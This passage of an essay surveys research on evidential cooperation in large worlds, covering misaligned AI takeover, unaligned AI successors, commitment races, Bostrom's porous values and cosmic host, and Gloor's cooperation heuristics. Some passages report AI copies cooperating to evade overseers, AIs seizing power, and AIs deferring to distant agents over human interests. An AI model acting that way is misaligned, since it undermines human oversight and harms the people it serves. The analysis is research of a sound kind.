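Suppose there are *m* equally powerful civilizations, and each builds one AI. Without ECL, each civilization determines all the values of one AI, whereas with ECL it determines 1/*m* of the values that all *m* AIs share, so its total influence is the same. If our civilization accidentally builds a paperclip maximizer, our own values therefore lose the same amount of influence with or without ECL. With a thousand civilizations, ECL would give paperclips a thousandth of the weight in a thousand regions instead of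 all the weight in one.

ECL may even make the loss greater. If cooperation lets each value system achieve twice as much with the same influence, a civilization that fails to give its AI the right values loses twice as much. Our carelessness would also be evidence that other civilizations are careless. If most of them neglected the problem because they expected their AIs to compromise, those AIs might end up compromising mostly among values that no evolved civilization wanted.

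Oesterheld was not entirely sure of his reply. Perhaps AIs that all want paperclips would recognize that other value systems originally had all the power, and so give those values more weight. Changing an AI's values might also merely move power from one cooperator to another. He described these as intuitions rather than arguments, and did not think they should affect anyone's priorities.

The second intuition is close to Finnveden's reason for worrying slightly less about AI takeover. If we give a misaligned AI's values half the weight of our own, it matters half as much to us whether our values or the AI's get a share in the compromise. But the compromise itself doesn't justify that weight, so we still need a reason to think that AIs with such values help our values elsewhere.

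### Whether an unaligned AI could be a good successor

In 2018, Christiano asked whether an AI that doesn't try to do what people want could still be a good successor to humanity. He would call it one if he preferred giving it control of the world to a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, the successor must be more than 90% as good as an aligned AI. The standard is higher if others would settle our space after we went extinct. With a weight of 0.45 on their values, extinction is 40% as good as an aligned AI and the gamble is 94% as good, so the successor must be better than that.

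Christiano distinguishes this from the question of whether an AI's own experiences matter. An AI might be able to suffer, and so deserve kind treatment, but still want things that would make the universe worthless. He worries that compassionate people will confuse the two questions, especially if companies build AIs to seem sympathetic. Many people compare AIs to children, whose choices we should welcome even if we don't understand them. Christiano thinks an automated PepsiCo that spreads through space and pursues something like profit is just as realistic a comparison.

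But he thinks that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors. In his main example, which he admits is implausible, we simulate Earth until evolution produces a civilization slightly less advanced than ours, and then give that civilization control of our world. If every civilization did the same, each would give up its home and get a new one from whoever was simulating it, and all of them would avoid a 10% risk of extinction.

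A selfish civilization could accept a new home and also keep its old one. Christiano therefore suggests testing whether the simulated civilization would hand over control in our position, and giving control only to one that would. If one civilization in ten passes, we have to run about ten simulations to find one that does. This resembles acausal trade more than ECL, because help depends on a prediction about the recipient. Christiano also offers a reason that causal decision theorists could accept, which is that we might be the civilization in the simulation and our generosity might get us out.

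These tests would be hard to carry out. A perfect simulation needs more computing power than the civilization inside it uses, so each civilization could pass control only to a smaller one. To avoid this, a civilization would have to predict what aliens would do without simulating them completely. Christiano thinks it could learn a lot by running many partial simulations under different conditions. A critic in the discussion of his essay thought such predictions might be about as hard as aligning an AI.

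Another critic asked whether Christiano was counting the same reason twice, since his argument starts from the golden rule. If we care about aliens because of this rule and then add more concern for them because of decision theory, we may be too generous. Christiano agreed that if decision theory explains the intuition behind the rule, that intuition is weaker evidence about what we value. The same worry applies to Finnveden's weight of 0.45, which adds 0.27 from ECL to a direct concern of 0.18.

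Christiano's argument is strongest for AIs whose origins resemble ours, as in his simulation. He guessed that unaligned AI in general would recover about 25% of the value we lose by failing to align it, but said more thought could reduce this to zero or raise it above 90%. He still strongly preferred to build aligned AI, because people could then take their time before making irreversible decisions. He saw the search for good successors as a backup plan, and his best guess was that which AIs would be good successors was the most important question in moral philosophy at the time.

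Others think 25% may be too pessimistic. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that many people dismiss a future run by unaligned AIs because they picture a paperclip maximizer and assume that AIs will have strange or random preferences unless people make extraordinary efforts to prevent it. An AI trained on human writing may indeed want something much closer to what people want. But an AI that seizes power has done something its makers presumably tried to prevent, which is a reason to expect its values to be worse than those of a typical AI.

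Forethought has more recently defended handing decisions to AIs that reflect carefully about ethics. It argues that if some things are objectively valuable, we should pursue them even when we want something else, and such AIs could help find them. If nothing is objectively valuable, the AIs' reflection would produce an improved version of human values. This second claim requires AIs that start from human values, because an AI that starts with a desire for paperclips might reflect just as carefully and only refine that desire.

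Reflective AIs could also decide to be selfish but cooperative, working only with agents powerful enough to be useful partners. They might then cooperate with one another, and with distant civilizations through ECL, while humans who had given up their power got nothing.

### How good a human-controlled future would be

The comparisons so far assume that a human-controlled future would be good. Distant participants in ECL might disagree. Oesterheld (2017) notes that AI safety work benefits them only to the extent that human values resemble theirs. He imagines happy, art-loving aliens who enslave trillions of less intelligent beings. Many people would object to such a civilization, and many participants might similarly object to ours if we keep mistreating animals.

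Humans might also give an AI the wrong part of their values. People can want different things for distant societies than for their own surroundings. Even if humans and aliens want much the same things for distant societies, an AI built to satisfy people's everyday wishes may do little to promote those shared values.

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt discuss a future in which humans stay in control and countries about as democratic as France control most of the resources in space. The rough guess of Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, is that this future would score about 10% to 20% on a scale where 0 is an AI that maximizes something he doesn't care about and 100% is the best achievable future. He expects most of the loss to come from people not thinking carefully about what to do with so much space, and some from disagreements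 that would remain even if they did.

If this is right, improving human decisions could be worth more than keeping humans in control. Greenblatt compares two scenarios. In the first, the chance of AI takeover is 5% and a human future is worth 10%, which gives an expected value of 9.5%. In the second, the chance of takeover is 80% and a human future is worth 50%, which gives 10%. He adds that accepting so much more risk would be a terrible trade, and that pursuing an outcome that is better by one's own values can be less cooperative than reducing a risk that threatens everyone.

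His numbers also affect the discount on AI takeover. In the example with invented probabilities, an AI's success was worth 0.125 if it used all its resources efficiently for its own values. That is small compared with an ideal human future worth 1, but close to a human future worth 0.15. Finnveden's conclusion that ECL reduces the value of alignment work by less than half is therefore much better supported if humans would use most of their resources well.

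But the comparison is unfair to humans in one respect. When people disagree, some of the resources that don't serve Greenblatt's values go to things other people want, and other people's values also count under ECL. They probably deserve more weight than a random AI's values, since we have better reason to think that our choices are evidence about agents who hold them. Resources are a complete loss only if people waste them or use them for things no participant cares about.

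*AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* suggests that AI safety researchers aim for human control partly because it seems much easier than making AIs do what is morally good. But some traits that lead to good outcomes might be about as easy to train as obedience, and those traits could still do some good if an AI escaped human control.

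## Influencing how future people and AI systems cooperate

Most of the resources that ECL could redirect will belong to people and AI systems that don't exist yet. Finnveden gives two reasons to think they will be better placed than we are to act on ECL. They will know much more about which other value systems exist, and they will decide directly how to use stars and galaxies, which should take into account what other civilizations want.

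A small change in our successors' behavior could therefore matter more than anything we do for distant agents ourselves. Suppose cooperation makes a successful future worth 5% or 30% more, as in the middle row of the table based on Treutlein's formulas. If our work makes our successors one percentage point more likely to cooperate, and other civilizations do similar work with the same effect, we gain about as much as we would by reducing the risk of losing the future altogether by 0.05 or 0.3 percentage points. It is much less clear that anyone today can make our successors a whole percentage point more likely to cooperate.

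### What can wait

Finnveden would let our successors answer most questions about what humanity should eventually do. Nobody has to decide now how much of a galaxy to devote to art, or which method of comparing value systems is fairest. If our successors felt bound by our guesses, they would lose the benefit of knowing more. He is mainly interested in mistakes that could permanently prevent them from deciding well.

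One way to help is to make humanity more likely to build a healthy and philosophically competent civilization. As he points out, we already knew this was important, so here ECL supports an existing priority without adding a new one.

Such a civilization could still fail to cooperate. In Oesterheld's line of players, the first player has no reason to give once he knows his position. Successors who discover that they are among the most powerful civilizations anywhere would be in a similar situation, because they could help many others but few could help them.

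Nick Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, raises a similar problem. Powerful distant agents might be happy for us to postpone most decisions until we know more, but only if our successors will still be inclined to respect what those agents want. Some self-interested reasons for respecting it depend on uncertainty that better-informed successors may no longer have. We can leave our successors to work out what other agents want, but we may not be able to leave them to decide whether to care about it.

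### Committing too soon and learning too much

Some irreversible mistakes are specific to decision theory. One is committing hastily in a commitment race, where each party hurries to bind itself to a demand so that the others have to give way.

Suppose two civilizations are dividing 100 units, and each can commit to demanding 80. If neither commits, each gets 50. If only one does, it gets 80 and the other accepts 20. If both do, they can't agree and both get nothing. A civilization that cares only about its own share can expect to get more on average by committing if it thinks the other is less than 60% likely to commit.

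Finnveden thinks ECL could discourage such gambles, which would be a reason to spread knowledge of it. In the example, the two civilizations' shares add up to 100 unless both commit, in which case they add up to zero. A civilization that gives the other's values as much weight as its own therefore gains nothing by committing. With the weight of 0.45 from his earlier example, a civilization should commit only if it thinks the other has less than about a 23% chance of committing.

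Another mistake is to learn too much too early, because people lose evidential influence over what they already know. Finnveden notes that we have no formal decision theory under which learning is always harmless.

This complicates the plan of relying on better-informed successors. They need to learn what distant agents want without learning what those agents do. That may be hard, since a simulation detailed enough to reveal a civilization's values would probably reveal its decisions too.

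Oesterheld recommends committing early to cooperate, which would guard against the harm from learning too much, but a badly chosen commitment could do as much harm. Promising to help a broad range of values is much less dangerous than promising never to accept less than 80 units, but people who barely understand the subject may not be able to tell which promises they will regret.

Finnveden suggests that it might be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these topics until both they and we are more competent. Such thinking could reduce the risks if done carefully and increase them if not, because the danger lies in learning things and making commitments in the wrong order. A drawback of waiting is that people may want those same AI systems to help work out the right order.

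### Research and persuasion

Oesterheld sees a need for research on how to construct the compromise, what participants value and which interventions help them most. Finnveden adds that a better understanding of ECL would help clarify what various decision theories recommend, and therefore where people could usefully intervene.

Few people do this work. The Center on Long-Term Risk's list of writing on ECL has nothing from 2019 to 2022 and nothing after 2025. Another researcher might make progress quickly, although the gaps could also mean that those who looked into the subject found little worth pursuing.

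Oesterheld warns that research can also do harm if someone investigates whether a compromise benefits her, or whether others are cooperating, before committing herself to cooperate. In his example of the cake machine, an agent who learns that the machine makes her favorite flavor may lose her reason to share. This danger seems remote for human researchers, who won't soon learn how many aliens cooperate, but it could be serious for AI systems that do research much faster than people.

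All participants gain when more people take part, so Oesterheld thinks small groups should perhaps promote ECL instead of helping distant agents directly. A person who spends her time persuading two others doubles her impact if each of them then does as much as she would have done. If everyone she persuades also recruits two people before stopping, ten rounds produce 1,024 cooperators. He expects this growth to end when promoters run out of people willing to think about such speculative topics.

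The doubling depends on how hard it is to persuade people. Someone who needs a whole career to win over one person only replaces herself. Her choice is also evidence about what small groups elsewhere choose. If they all promote ECL forever, nobody gets help, so the promoters or the people they recruit have to start helping at some point.

Promotion also multiplies the effects of any mistake in the argument. If DiGiovanni is right that ECL can't guide what humans do, each recruit may give up useful work and get nothing in return. Research should probably come before a large campaign, because a researcher who discovers that ECL doesn't work has wasted only her own time.

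### AI that reasons well about decisions

In principle, people could build the compromise into an AI directly, by making it identify the participants in ECL and combine their values. Oesterheld thought this might be about as hard as making an AI identify and combine human values, and tentatively guessed that participants would be somewhat easier to define than humans. But if ECL doesn't work, such an AI would serve aliens who do nothing for us, which would be much worse than serving just human values.

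He prefers to make sure that an AI uses the right decision theory and let it discover the compromise itself. The AI could then correct our mistakes. If it found that no other agents exist, it could stop spending resources on them. Because few people were working on this and the gains could be large, he could imagine this work being among the most effective projects that effective altruists had considered.

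To take part in ECL, an AI must also believe in places it can't observe and care about them. Oesterheld focused on decision theory because he thought the other requirements were harder to influence. The experiment in which training moved Moonshot's model toward causal decision theory supports the idea that developers can influence an AI's decision theory. It also suggests that developers who ignore decision theory may unintentionally make their AI systems less open to ECL.

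The right decision theory may also not be enough to make AIs cooperate. If DiGiovanni's doubts about influence across value systems apply to AIs too, an AI could reason perfectly and still do little for anyone who doesn't share its values.

An AI that reasons this way could also be more dangerous. Copies that cooperate without communicating might help one another evade the people who oversee them. An AI that considers what distant agents would do might give in to their threats as well as accept their offers. These risks are reasons to understand such reasoning before encouraging it in powerful systems. Understanding it matters even if no one encourages it, since AI systems may adopt it anyway.

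### How a misaligned AI treats others

If people lose control to a misaligned AI, it could still treat other civilizations well or badly, whether it meets them in space or bargains with ones it only infers to exist. Finnveden lists several ways to improve its conduct. People could try to avoid giving it spiteful values or values that make it unwilling to compromise. They could try to prevent it from making bad decisions early on, since they are more likely to be able to influence those than much later ones. They could also try to make it sympathetic to ECL.

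Spite and inflexibility can destroy the gains from trade. If an AI counts every unit another agent gains as a unit lost, a deal that gives each of them one unit is worth nothing to it. An AI that refuses all concessions would turn down even a deal in which it gave up one unit and got a hundred.

Finnveden thought ECL might make this kind of work 1.5 to 10 times as important, but he did not estimate how important it was to begin with. If it was a hundredth as valuable as preventing misalignment, even a tenfold increase would make it only a tenth as valuable.

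Humans might benefit as well. Finnveden suggests that an AI sympathetic to ECL might leave humanity a utopia the size of a solar system instead of killing everyone. For this to happen, some distant agents must specifically want civilizations like ours to survive, more than they want anything else the AI could do for them with the same resources. An agent that only wanted to maximize happiness might prefer the AI to use our solar system for happier minds than ours.

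How we treat early AI systems could also matter. A discussion on Redwood Research's blog about whether to keep promises to such systems raises the concern that breaking them might make other civilizations less willing to trade with us. One reader replies that breaking our promises would be evidence that civilizations like ours break theirs too, rather than cutting us off from them. The reader is unsure whether this would be bad for us, because it is unclear whether keeping promises makes early AIs elsewhere more likely to trade. The objection doesn't affect the ordinary reasons for keeping promises, such as making the AI systems more willing to trust us later.

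A more ambitious idea is to help distant misaligned AIs by trying to make it more likely that any misaligned AI on Earth would successfully pursue values those distant AIs approve of. Finnveden thinks it is very difficult to work out which changes to such an AI's behavior would be good or bad.

The values of distant AIs are hard even to guess. Oesterheld expects many of them to have simple approximations of their makers' values, or values learned indirectly. But when he wrote, he thought AI safety was too young a field to show how AIs' values would differ from those of evolved beings.

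The same change can also help one group and harm another. An AI that is better at achieving its goals is more useful to distant AIs that share them, but more dangerous to humans. An AI that trades more readily may do more for aliens, but if its goals involve suffering, trade could help it cause more. An AI that always gives way might encourage others to threaten it.

Removing spite from an AI looks safer than these changes because almost everyone who deals with the AI would benefit. It may also be easier than giving an AI the right values, though people who fail at one could also fail at the other. But an AI without spite might find it easier to take over if nobody wants to fight it.

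### Fallback values that are open to trade

People could also give an AI a modest additional goal that makes it worthwhile for others to trade with it. Bostrom's (2014) *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* calls such a goal a porous value. It concerns what happens across a huge region, but the AI can do its own local part using very few resources. For example, the AI might want every alien superintelligence to make a "cookie", a small object such as a particular data file. An alien AI could easily make one and in return gain some influence over what our AI does.

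To see how this might help humans, suppose an AI maximizes

*U* = *U*₁(1 + γ*U*₂),

leaving out a tiny extra term. Here *U*₁ measures success at its main goal, *U*₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that make a cookie, and γ is the importance of the cookies. Imagine that the attempt to give the AI human values failed, and its main goal is to make paperclips. It controls 100 billion galaxies, γ is 0.1 and no alien AI has yet made a cookie. Persuading 1% of them to make one would raise *U* by 0.1%, so the AI would give up as many as 100 million galaxies' worth of paperclips for it. (Bostrom puts this at a billion galaxies, but his formula gives a tenth of that.)

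He then assumes, pessimistically, that the alien AIs capture only 1% of what our AI is willing to give up, that only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have only 1% of the influence over what these AIs do. Using the corrected figure, humans would still get 100 galaxies.

This is acausal trade, since our AI cooperates only if it expects cooperating to change what alien AIs do. But Bostrom also suggests that other civilizations might be more likely to build such AIs if we do, which is the reasoning behind ECL. Oesterheld similarly recommends giving an AI backup goals that make compromise easy, in case it doesn't end up with the values its makers intended.

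The goal could go wrong in several ways. If the AI cares about the share of all regions that contain a cookie, and intelligent life is extremely rare, alien AIs can barely change that share and our AI has no reason to cooperate with them. If it cares about the share of superintelligences that make a cookie, an alien AI can gain influence by copying itself. Rival AIs might waste as many resources competing for influence as they hope to gain. Bostrom considers counting only AIs that arose independently, but an alien AI would then gain influence by preventing others from arising.

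Another problem is that if a vast number of alien AIs take part, each one's influence could become so small that making a cookie is barely worthwhile. If they make the same cookies for someone else anyway, our AI can also enjoy them without giving anything up. Bostrom suggests ways to deal with these problems, but each makes the goal more complicated. The proposal is for people who can't work out in time how to give an AI the values they really want, so they may not manage the complicated version either. Bostrom considers the proposal a second-best option.

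### Comparing this work with alignment

*Comparing Alignment to other AGI interventions* (Soto, 2024) uses a simple model to compare the value of aligning AI with that of making it more cooperative. The basic version covers only AIs that end up controlling their regions. Its inputs include *F*, the fraction of these AIs that share our values, and *p*, the chance that we align our own AI.

To add ECL, Soto also needs the fraction of *civilizations* that share our values, *c*. Soto assumes that alignment is about equally hard for everyone, and that when another civilization's AI turns out misaligned, it has our values by luck with probability *F*. Then

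*F* = *cp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)*F*.

The first term counts civilizations with our values that align their AIs. The second counts other civilizations whose AIs don't share their makers' values but happen to share ours. If *p* is 50% and *F* is 5%, *c* is about 5.3%. The shortcut fails if alignment is very unlikely to succeed. If *p* were also 5%, the equation would imply that every civilization shares our values.

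Two further inputs, which Soto describes as guesses, are our influence on civilizations that share our values and on those that don't. Suppose these influences are 3% and 1%, and *p* and *F* are still 50% and 5%. If we work on making misaligned AI cooperative, other civilizations become more likely to do the same. Civilizations with other values then account for about 85% of the additional cooperative AIs elsewhere, because there are so many more of them.

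If we do more alignment work, civilizations with our values become more likely to build AIs that share them. But civilizations with other values also become more likely to align their AIs, which leaves fewer misaligned AIs that could have our values by chance. With the same inputs, this cancels about 30% of the gain in AIs with our values. Whether it is better to work on alignment or on making AIs cooperative still depends on how much easier one is than the other, and on how much we benefit when an AI with other values is cooperative.

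Soto adds a correction for "negative evidence." Our choosing one project is evidence that other civilizations choose it too, and also that they don't choose the alternatives. If our decision to work on cooperation means that distant civilizations do less alignment work, we have to subtract what that work would have achieved. Counting only the additional cooperation would make switching from alignment to cooperation look too good.

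### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024) gives a related argument for building cooperative AI, which doesn't require our choices to be evidence about anyone else's. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more powerful agents whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilizations, superintelligent AIs, the creators of a simulation we live in, or a god. Its members may have developed shared norms, much as countries have.

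If so, we could have prudential and moral reasons to respect those norms. The host may be able to affect us, now or later. We might also owe its members some deference, as a guest should follow the rules of someone else's house. And if there are objective moral truths, beings far more capable than us may know them better. Bostrom therefore argues that any superintelligence we build should be a good cosmic citizen that cooperates broadly and doesn't insist on human values no matter what.

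In practice, this supports much the same work as ECL. Bostrom thinks the host may care less about what a new AI wants than about how cooperative it is. That could depend on the AI's decision theory and on whether limited resources can satisfy it. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI with similar preferences could leave most of space to others and lose little, and Bostrom thinks giving an AI such preferences might be technically easier than fully aligning it with what humans want.

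ECL counts only the values of participants, whereas the host's wishes might matter because it is powerful, even if it would never do anything for us. The argument for deferring to the host is therefore riskier to act on, since we have almost no evidence about what the host wants, and powerful agents may have terrible values. Deferring could also lead an AI to sacrifice human interests to a host that doesn't exist.

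The argument also bears on how fast to develop AI. Bostrom tentatively concludes that the host would dislike delays that greatly raise the risk that we never build superintelligence. He is less worried about short pauses that end by themselves, such as a leading developer stopping for six months to check its safety measures. If a delay adds little to the risk of never building superintelligence, he thinks the host may prefer that we solve alignment first, as long as the resulting AI is reasonably friendly to the host.

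That preference could reverse if alignment failures everywhere produced AIs with the same goal. The host might then consist mostly of such AIs, and they would welcome another one. If failures instead produced AIs with many competing goals that demand vast resources, Bostrom thinks the host might want us to succeed at alignment.

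## Choosing what to work on

Someone who leaves the largest questions to better-informed successors still has to decide what to do with her own career. In principle, she should choose whatever adds most to the compromise utility function. In his second post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Gloor describes what working this out would involve and urges readers not to try. She would have to list the values of all ECL participants and identify the best projects for each value system in every situation a participant might face. She would then have to predict which projects imperfect people would actually choose, and adjust the weights until every value system gained about equally.

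He looks instead for cooperation heuristics that people can follow. A good one would benefit all value systems about equally if every participant followed it as carefully as they could. His suggestions explore what would follow if ECL works, but he is not convinced that ECL has strong practical implications.

Participants differ in ways that make a shared rule hard to find. Some have rare values, some know a lot about what other people want, and some would have to abandon years of work to cooperate. If such differences affect who cooperates, one participant's choice may be poor evidence about another's. Gloor thinks participants can avoid this problem by choosing a fairly abstract rule, such as helping wherever they are best placed.

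### Shared projects and comparative advantage

One way participants can gain is by working on projects that several value systems favor, even if none ranks them first. Gloor imagines supporters of four value systems focusing on one project and supporters of four others focusing on a second. Supporters of some value systems from both groups might also give part of their attention to a third.

The other way is to use comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a project if she gives up less by doing it than others would. Her training, job or contacts may make her much better at serving someone else's values than her own. In his first post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Gloor gives the example of an influential adviser. She can steer everyone toward her own priorities, or she can study what other value systems recommend and give advice that serves all of them.

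Shared projects are safer because a person whose values they serve gets something from them even if ECL is wrong. Comparative advantage may lead her to work that does nothing for her values or even harms them, so she needs more confidence that distant agents will make up for it. Gloor still expects cooperation based on comparative advantage to produce particularly large gains. If cautious people stick to shared projects, value systems that few such projects serve will gain little.

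### An illustration with two people and two causes

Maria wants only to reduce animal suffering, but she is an experienced epidemiologist. David wants only to prevent pandemics, but he knows a lot about making meat substitutes. The table gives invented figures for what each can achieve in a year, in units that count equally for either cause.

| | Reducing animal suffering | Preventing pandemics |
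|---|---|---|
| Maria | 4 | 10 |
| David | 10 | 4 |

Each is two and a half times as productive in the other's cause, so both causes do better if they swap.

| Who works on the other's cause | Animal suffering | Pandemics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Only Maria | 0 | 14 | 14 |

If Maria and David know and trust each other, they can agree to swap and don't need ECL. Suppose instead that David has never heard of Maria and keeps working on pandemics. If she switches anyway, the total still rises from 8 to 14, but animals get nothing. For her switch to do good by her own values, she now depends on distant people in David's position to help animals where they live.

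If no such people exist and nobody else follows her, she loses the 4 units she would have achieved for animals. The loss is far larger if her choice is evidence only about people like herself. For example, if a thousand distant Marias switch along with her and there are no distant Davids, animals lose 4,004 units.

If there are equally many Marias and Davids, Maria breaks even when her choice is 40% as much evidence about Davids as about Marias, because each Maria who switches takes away 4 units and each David who switches adds 10. Finnveden's guess of one third would be slightly too low to justify switching. So an advantage that easily justifies a deal between two friends may not be enough for ECL.

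David can have a comparative advantage in helping animals even if Maria is better at it. Suppose he is new to both fields and can produce only 3 units for animals or 1 for pandemic prevention, while Maria can produce 4 or 10. She gives up 2.5 units of pandemic prevention for every unit she produces for animals, while he gives up only a third of a unit. If they swap causes completely, the total rises from 5 to 13, but animals get 3 units instead of 4. If Maria keeps spending 40% of her time on animals, the total is only 10.6, but both causes gain, with 4.6 units for animals and 6 for pandemic prevention. A rule that maximizes the total can therefore leave one side worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

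### Gloor's procedure

Gloor suggests starting with the value systems we can observe on Earth and giving each a provisional weight based on how many of its supporters take ECL seriously and how influential those supporters are.

Next, she corrects for historical accident. A movement's first members affect who joins later, so one value system may dominate merely because a few of them were persuasive. If 80% of the people interested in ECL hold one view, but surveys suggest that only 40% would if the movement had started elsewhere, she should move that view's weight toward 40%. Gloor would perhaps include the moral intuitions of people who are skeptical about ECL. This need not conflict with Oesterheld's advice to leave out non-participants, because she uses the skeptics' intuitions only to estimate what participants elsewhere might value.

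She then finds out which projects would help each value system most, preferably by asking its supporters. She can't study every value system, so Gloor suggests choosing partly at random among unfamiliar ones, with a higher probability for more common ones. Someone who draws a rare value system may soon be one of the few outsiders who understand it, which gives her a comparative advantage in helping it.

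Once she has a list of projects, she looks for ways to reduce the harm that supporters of different values do to one another. Oesterheld cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks charities on opposite sides of an issue such as gun control should redirect equal amounts of their money to a cause they agree on. If one side has $3 million and the other $2 million, each could redirect $2 million. The larger side would still be $1 million ahead, and the shared cause would get $4 million. She should also change projects that could help other value systems more at little sacrifice, and look for projects that would benefit nearly everyone but are on nobody's list.

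Some value systems will lose more than others from these changes. Gloor recommends roughly identifying the ones that lose more and giving them extra weight. In the example where David is new to both fields, this would give Maria a reason to keep spending some of her time on animals.

She considers her own skills only after that. She compares herself with other people on Earth who are interested in ECL, because comparing herself with unknown agents on other planets would be hopeless. If she is clearly better placed than they are for one of the projects, she should mostly work on that one. If several projects are close, she should choose among them at random, with probabilities that reflect their weights.

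Randomizing prevents people who reason alike from all making the same choice. Suppose a hundred participants are equally good at two projects, with weights of 60% and 40%. If they all pick the project with more weight, nobody works on the other, but if each chooses at random according to the weights, about 40 will. This is more useful when the first few people on a project achieve more than those who join later.

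A puzzle that Oesterheld adapts from Hofstadter shows how much it helps to coordinate directly. A trillionaire writes to 20 people and promises a billion dollars to each person who replies, but only if exactly five do. They can't communicate, and if they all reason to the same definite answer, either everyone replies or nobody does. Their best option is for each to reply with probability one quarter, which gives a 20% chance of exactly five replies. If their letters were numbered and they all settled on the rule that numbers 1 to 5 should reply, they would be certain to succeed.

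People on Earth can talk to each other, so Gloor suggests that those interested in ECL meet, compare their skills and divide up the work. Finally, he suggests they check their plans against Oesterheld's list of simple rules, in case the procedure has led to something crazy. These rules include serving whichever value system has the most at stake in a decision, and asking whether cooperators with other values would plausibly have made the same decision.

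Many of these steps depend on intuition, which leaves room for bias. Gloor hopes that if people sincerely look for an impartial rule, their mistakes will give any particular value system too much weight about as often as too little. This seems too optimistic about mistakes that everyone tends to make. If a value system is hard to understand, nearly all participants will struggle with it, and their errors won't cancel out.

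### How a rule can favor one's own side

Gloor uses two imaginary value systems to illustrate superrationalizing, which means following a biased rule while thinking it is impartial. Straightforwardists favor practical projects that most other participants also favor, while Complicatedists get little from those projects.

Suppose the Straightforwardists decide to look for projects that benefit many value systems, without thinking very hard about what other people value. They accept this crude rule because it suits them, so their choice is poor evidence that Complicatedists elsewhere will adopt it.

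Complicatedists can make the opposite mistake. They worry that others will overlook them, so they try to leave nobody out and spend much of their effort on Supercomplicatedism, which has very few supporters and is even harder to serve. They hope that other participants will take the same care with Complicatedism. But Complicatedists are cautious because their own values are at risk, and participants whose values are safe don't share that caution.

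Both groups need a procedure they could defend without knowing which group they belonged to. By Gloor's standard, the procedure should benefit both value systems equally in expectation, after accounting for how common and powerful their supporters are. Straightforwardists then have to look for good ways to help Complicatedism, and Complicatedists have to accept some risk that others will miss an opportunity.

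The two agents with the cake machine could avoid bias by committing to a compromise before they knew who would benefit from it, but Gloor doubts that humans can. Even someone who has thought little about ECL probably has a rough idea of whether a given compromise would favor her. If she commits because she expects it to favor her, her decision is no evidence that people with worse prospects will commit too.

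People can also break the rule they claim to follow by randomizing half-heartedly. Suppose someone promises to work for a rare value system if she rolls a six five times in a row, which has a chance of 1 in 7,776. She can easily promise this without meaning it, because she will almost certainly never have to do it. But if 7,776 people make the same promise, on average only one of them will roll five sixes. If people like her back out when that happens, nobody works for the rare value system.

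### Backing whatever is popular

People who hear that a project is "good from the perspective of ECL" may support it without checking whether they could do something better. Gloor is wary of such labels because a value system can lose even if every participant always does something good for the compromise as a whole.

As an invented example, suppose there are 90 Straightforwardists and 10 Complicatedists. Anyone can produce 1 unit for Straightforwardism by joining a popular project. Complicatedism is hard to serve, and its own supporters manage only half a unit each. But five of the Straightforwardists have jobs that would let them produce 8 units each for Complicatedism.

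| What people do | Straightforwardism | Complicatedism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone serves their own values | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Everyone joins the popular project | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The five use their special opportunity and everyone else joins the popular project | 95 | 40 | 135 |

When the Complicatedists join the popular project, the total rises by 5 units, but none of the gain serves their own values. They benefit only if the five people with unusual opportunities notice and use those opportunities. This is also why an ideal compromise, using methods such as variance normalization, gives extra weight to values that are hard to serve.

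The Complicatedists might join the popular project anyway, reasoning that if they do their part for the common good, people elsewhere will do theirs. Gloor considers this sound in theory but risky. The Complicatedists need other people to look carefully for ways to serve unusual values. If they never look for such opportunities themselves, despite having the most reason to, they can hardly expect people who already benefit from the popular project to look for them.

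Gloor concludes that participants should join the popular project only if it is their comparative advantage. This may be hard to judge honestly, because popular projects often bring status and agreeable people may join them because disagreement about priorities bothers them. Still, popular projects carry a lot of weight in the compromise because so many value systems favor them, and Gloor expects that participants should often choose them.

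### Why more partners may not help

Gloor argues that a person doesn't gain most by helping as many value systems as possible. Doing so would give more agents a reason to cooperate with her, but these new partners would also want a share of everyone's effort.

Adding value systems to a compromise does not by itself increase the work done for each one. Suppose each value system has 1,000 supporters, and everyone divides their effort equally among all the value systems. With three value systems, each gets a third of the work of 3,000 people, or the work of 1,000 people. With 300, each gets a three-hundredth of the work of 300,000 people, which is the same amount. Cooperation still helps if it puts better-suited people on each task.

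Including more value systems also takes time. If it takes a week to learn what one of them recommends, it takes almost six years to learn what 300 recommend. Someone with unlimited computing power would do best to include everyone, because she could always find the ideal match between a person and a task. Gloor recommends that humans concentrate on familiar value systems and any others that offer large gains. He counts personal familiarity with a value system as a comparative advantage in itself.

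This advice is in tension with Oesterheld's warning that people who exclude other cooperators should expect cooperators elsewhere to exclude them. Gloor's rule is easier to defend if everyone applies it, because distant civilizations will know values that we don't and can promote them. But values that few people anywhere understand would still be neglected, as Complicatedists fear.

Gloor's argument also weakens a common reason for taking ECL seriously, which is that if our choices might affect an enormous number of agents, perhaps even a small chance that ECL works should dominate our decisions. *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (Treutlein, 2018) presents three wagers for the view that ECL should affect what people do. Gloor thinks the scope of our influence alone can't support a strong wager, because our help has to serve correspondingly more value systems. He thinks the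 gains come from shared projects and comparative advantage.

In a comment included in Gloor's post, Oesterheld replies that there is still a wager in favor of believing our influence is wide. Suppose that on a narrow view, a person influences 10 agents with her values and nobody else, while on a wide view she influences a million with her values and 200,000 with other values. Her choice matters far more if the wide view is true, so she should give that possibility a great deal of attention.

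Even so, on the wide view she gains from cooperating only if others can provide more than five units for each one they give up, because five agents who share her values follow her for every one who doesn't.

Gloor's argument about numbers also doesn't apply when people want the same thing, because they don't have to divide it. In Forethought's example of a million galaxy owners, each would gain more from their shared good if there were more owners.

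By contrast, people who combine different values could gain a hundredfold only if they found something nearly ideal for a hundred value systems at once, and Forethought doubts that this usually exists. The number of agents in the universe can therefore make ECL much more important, but only for people who share some concern with a great many of the agents they influence.
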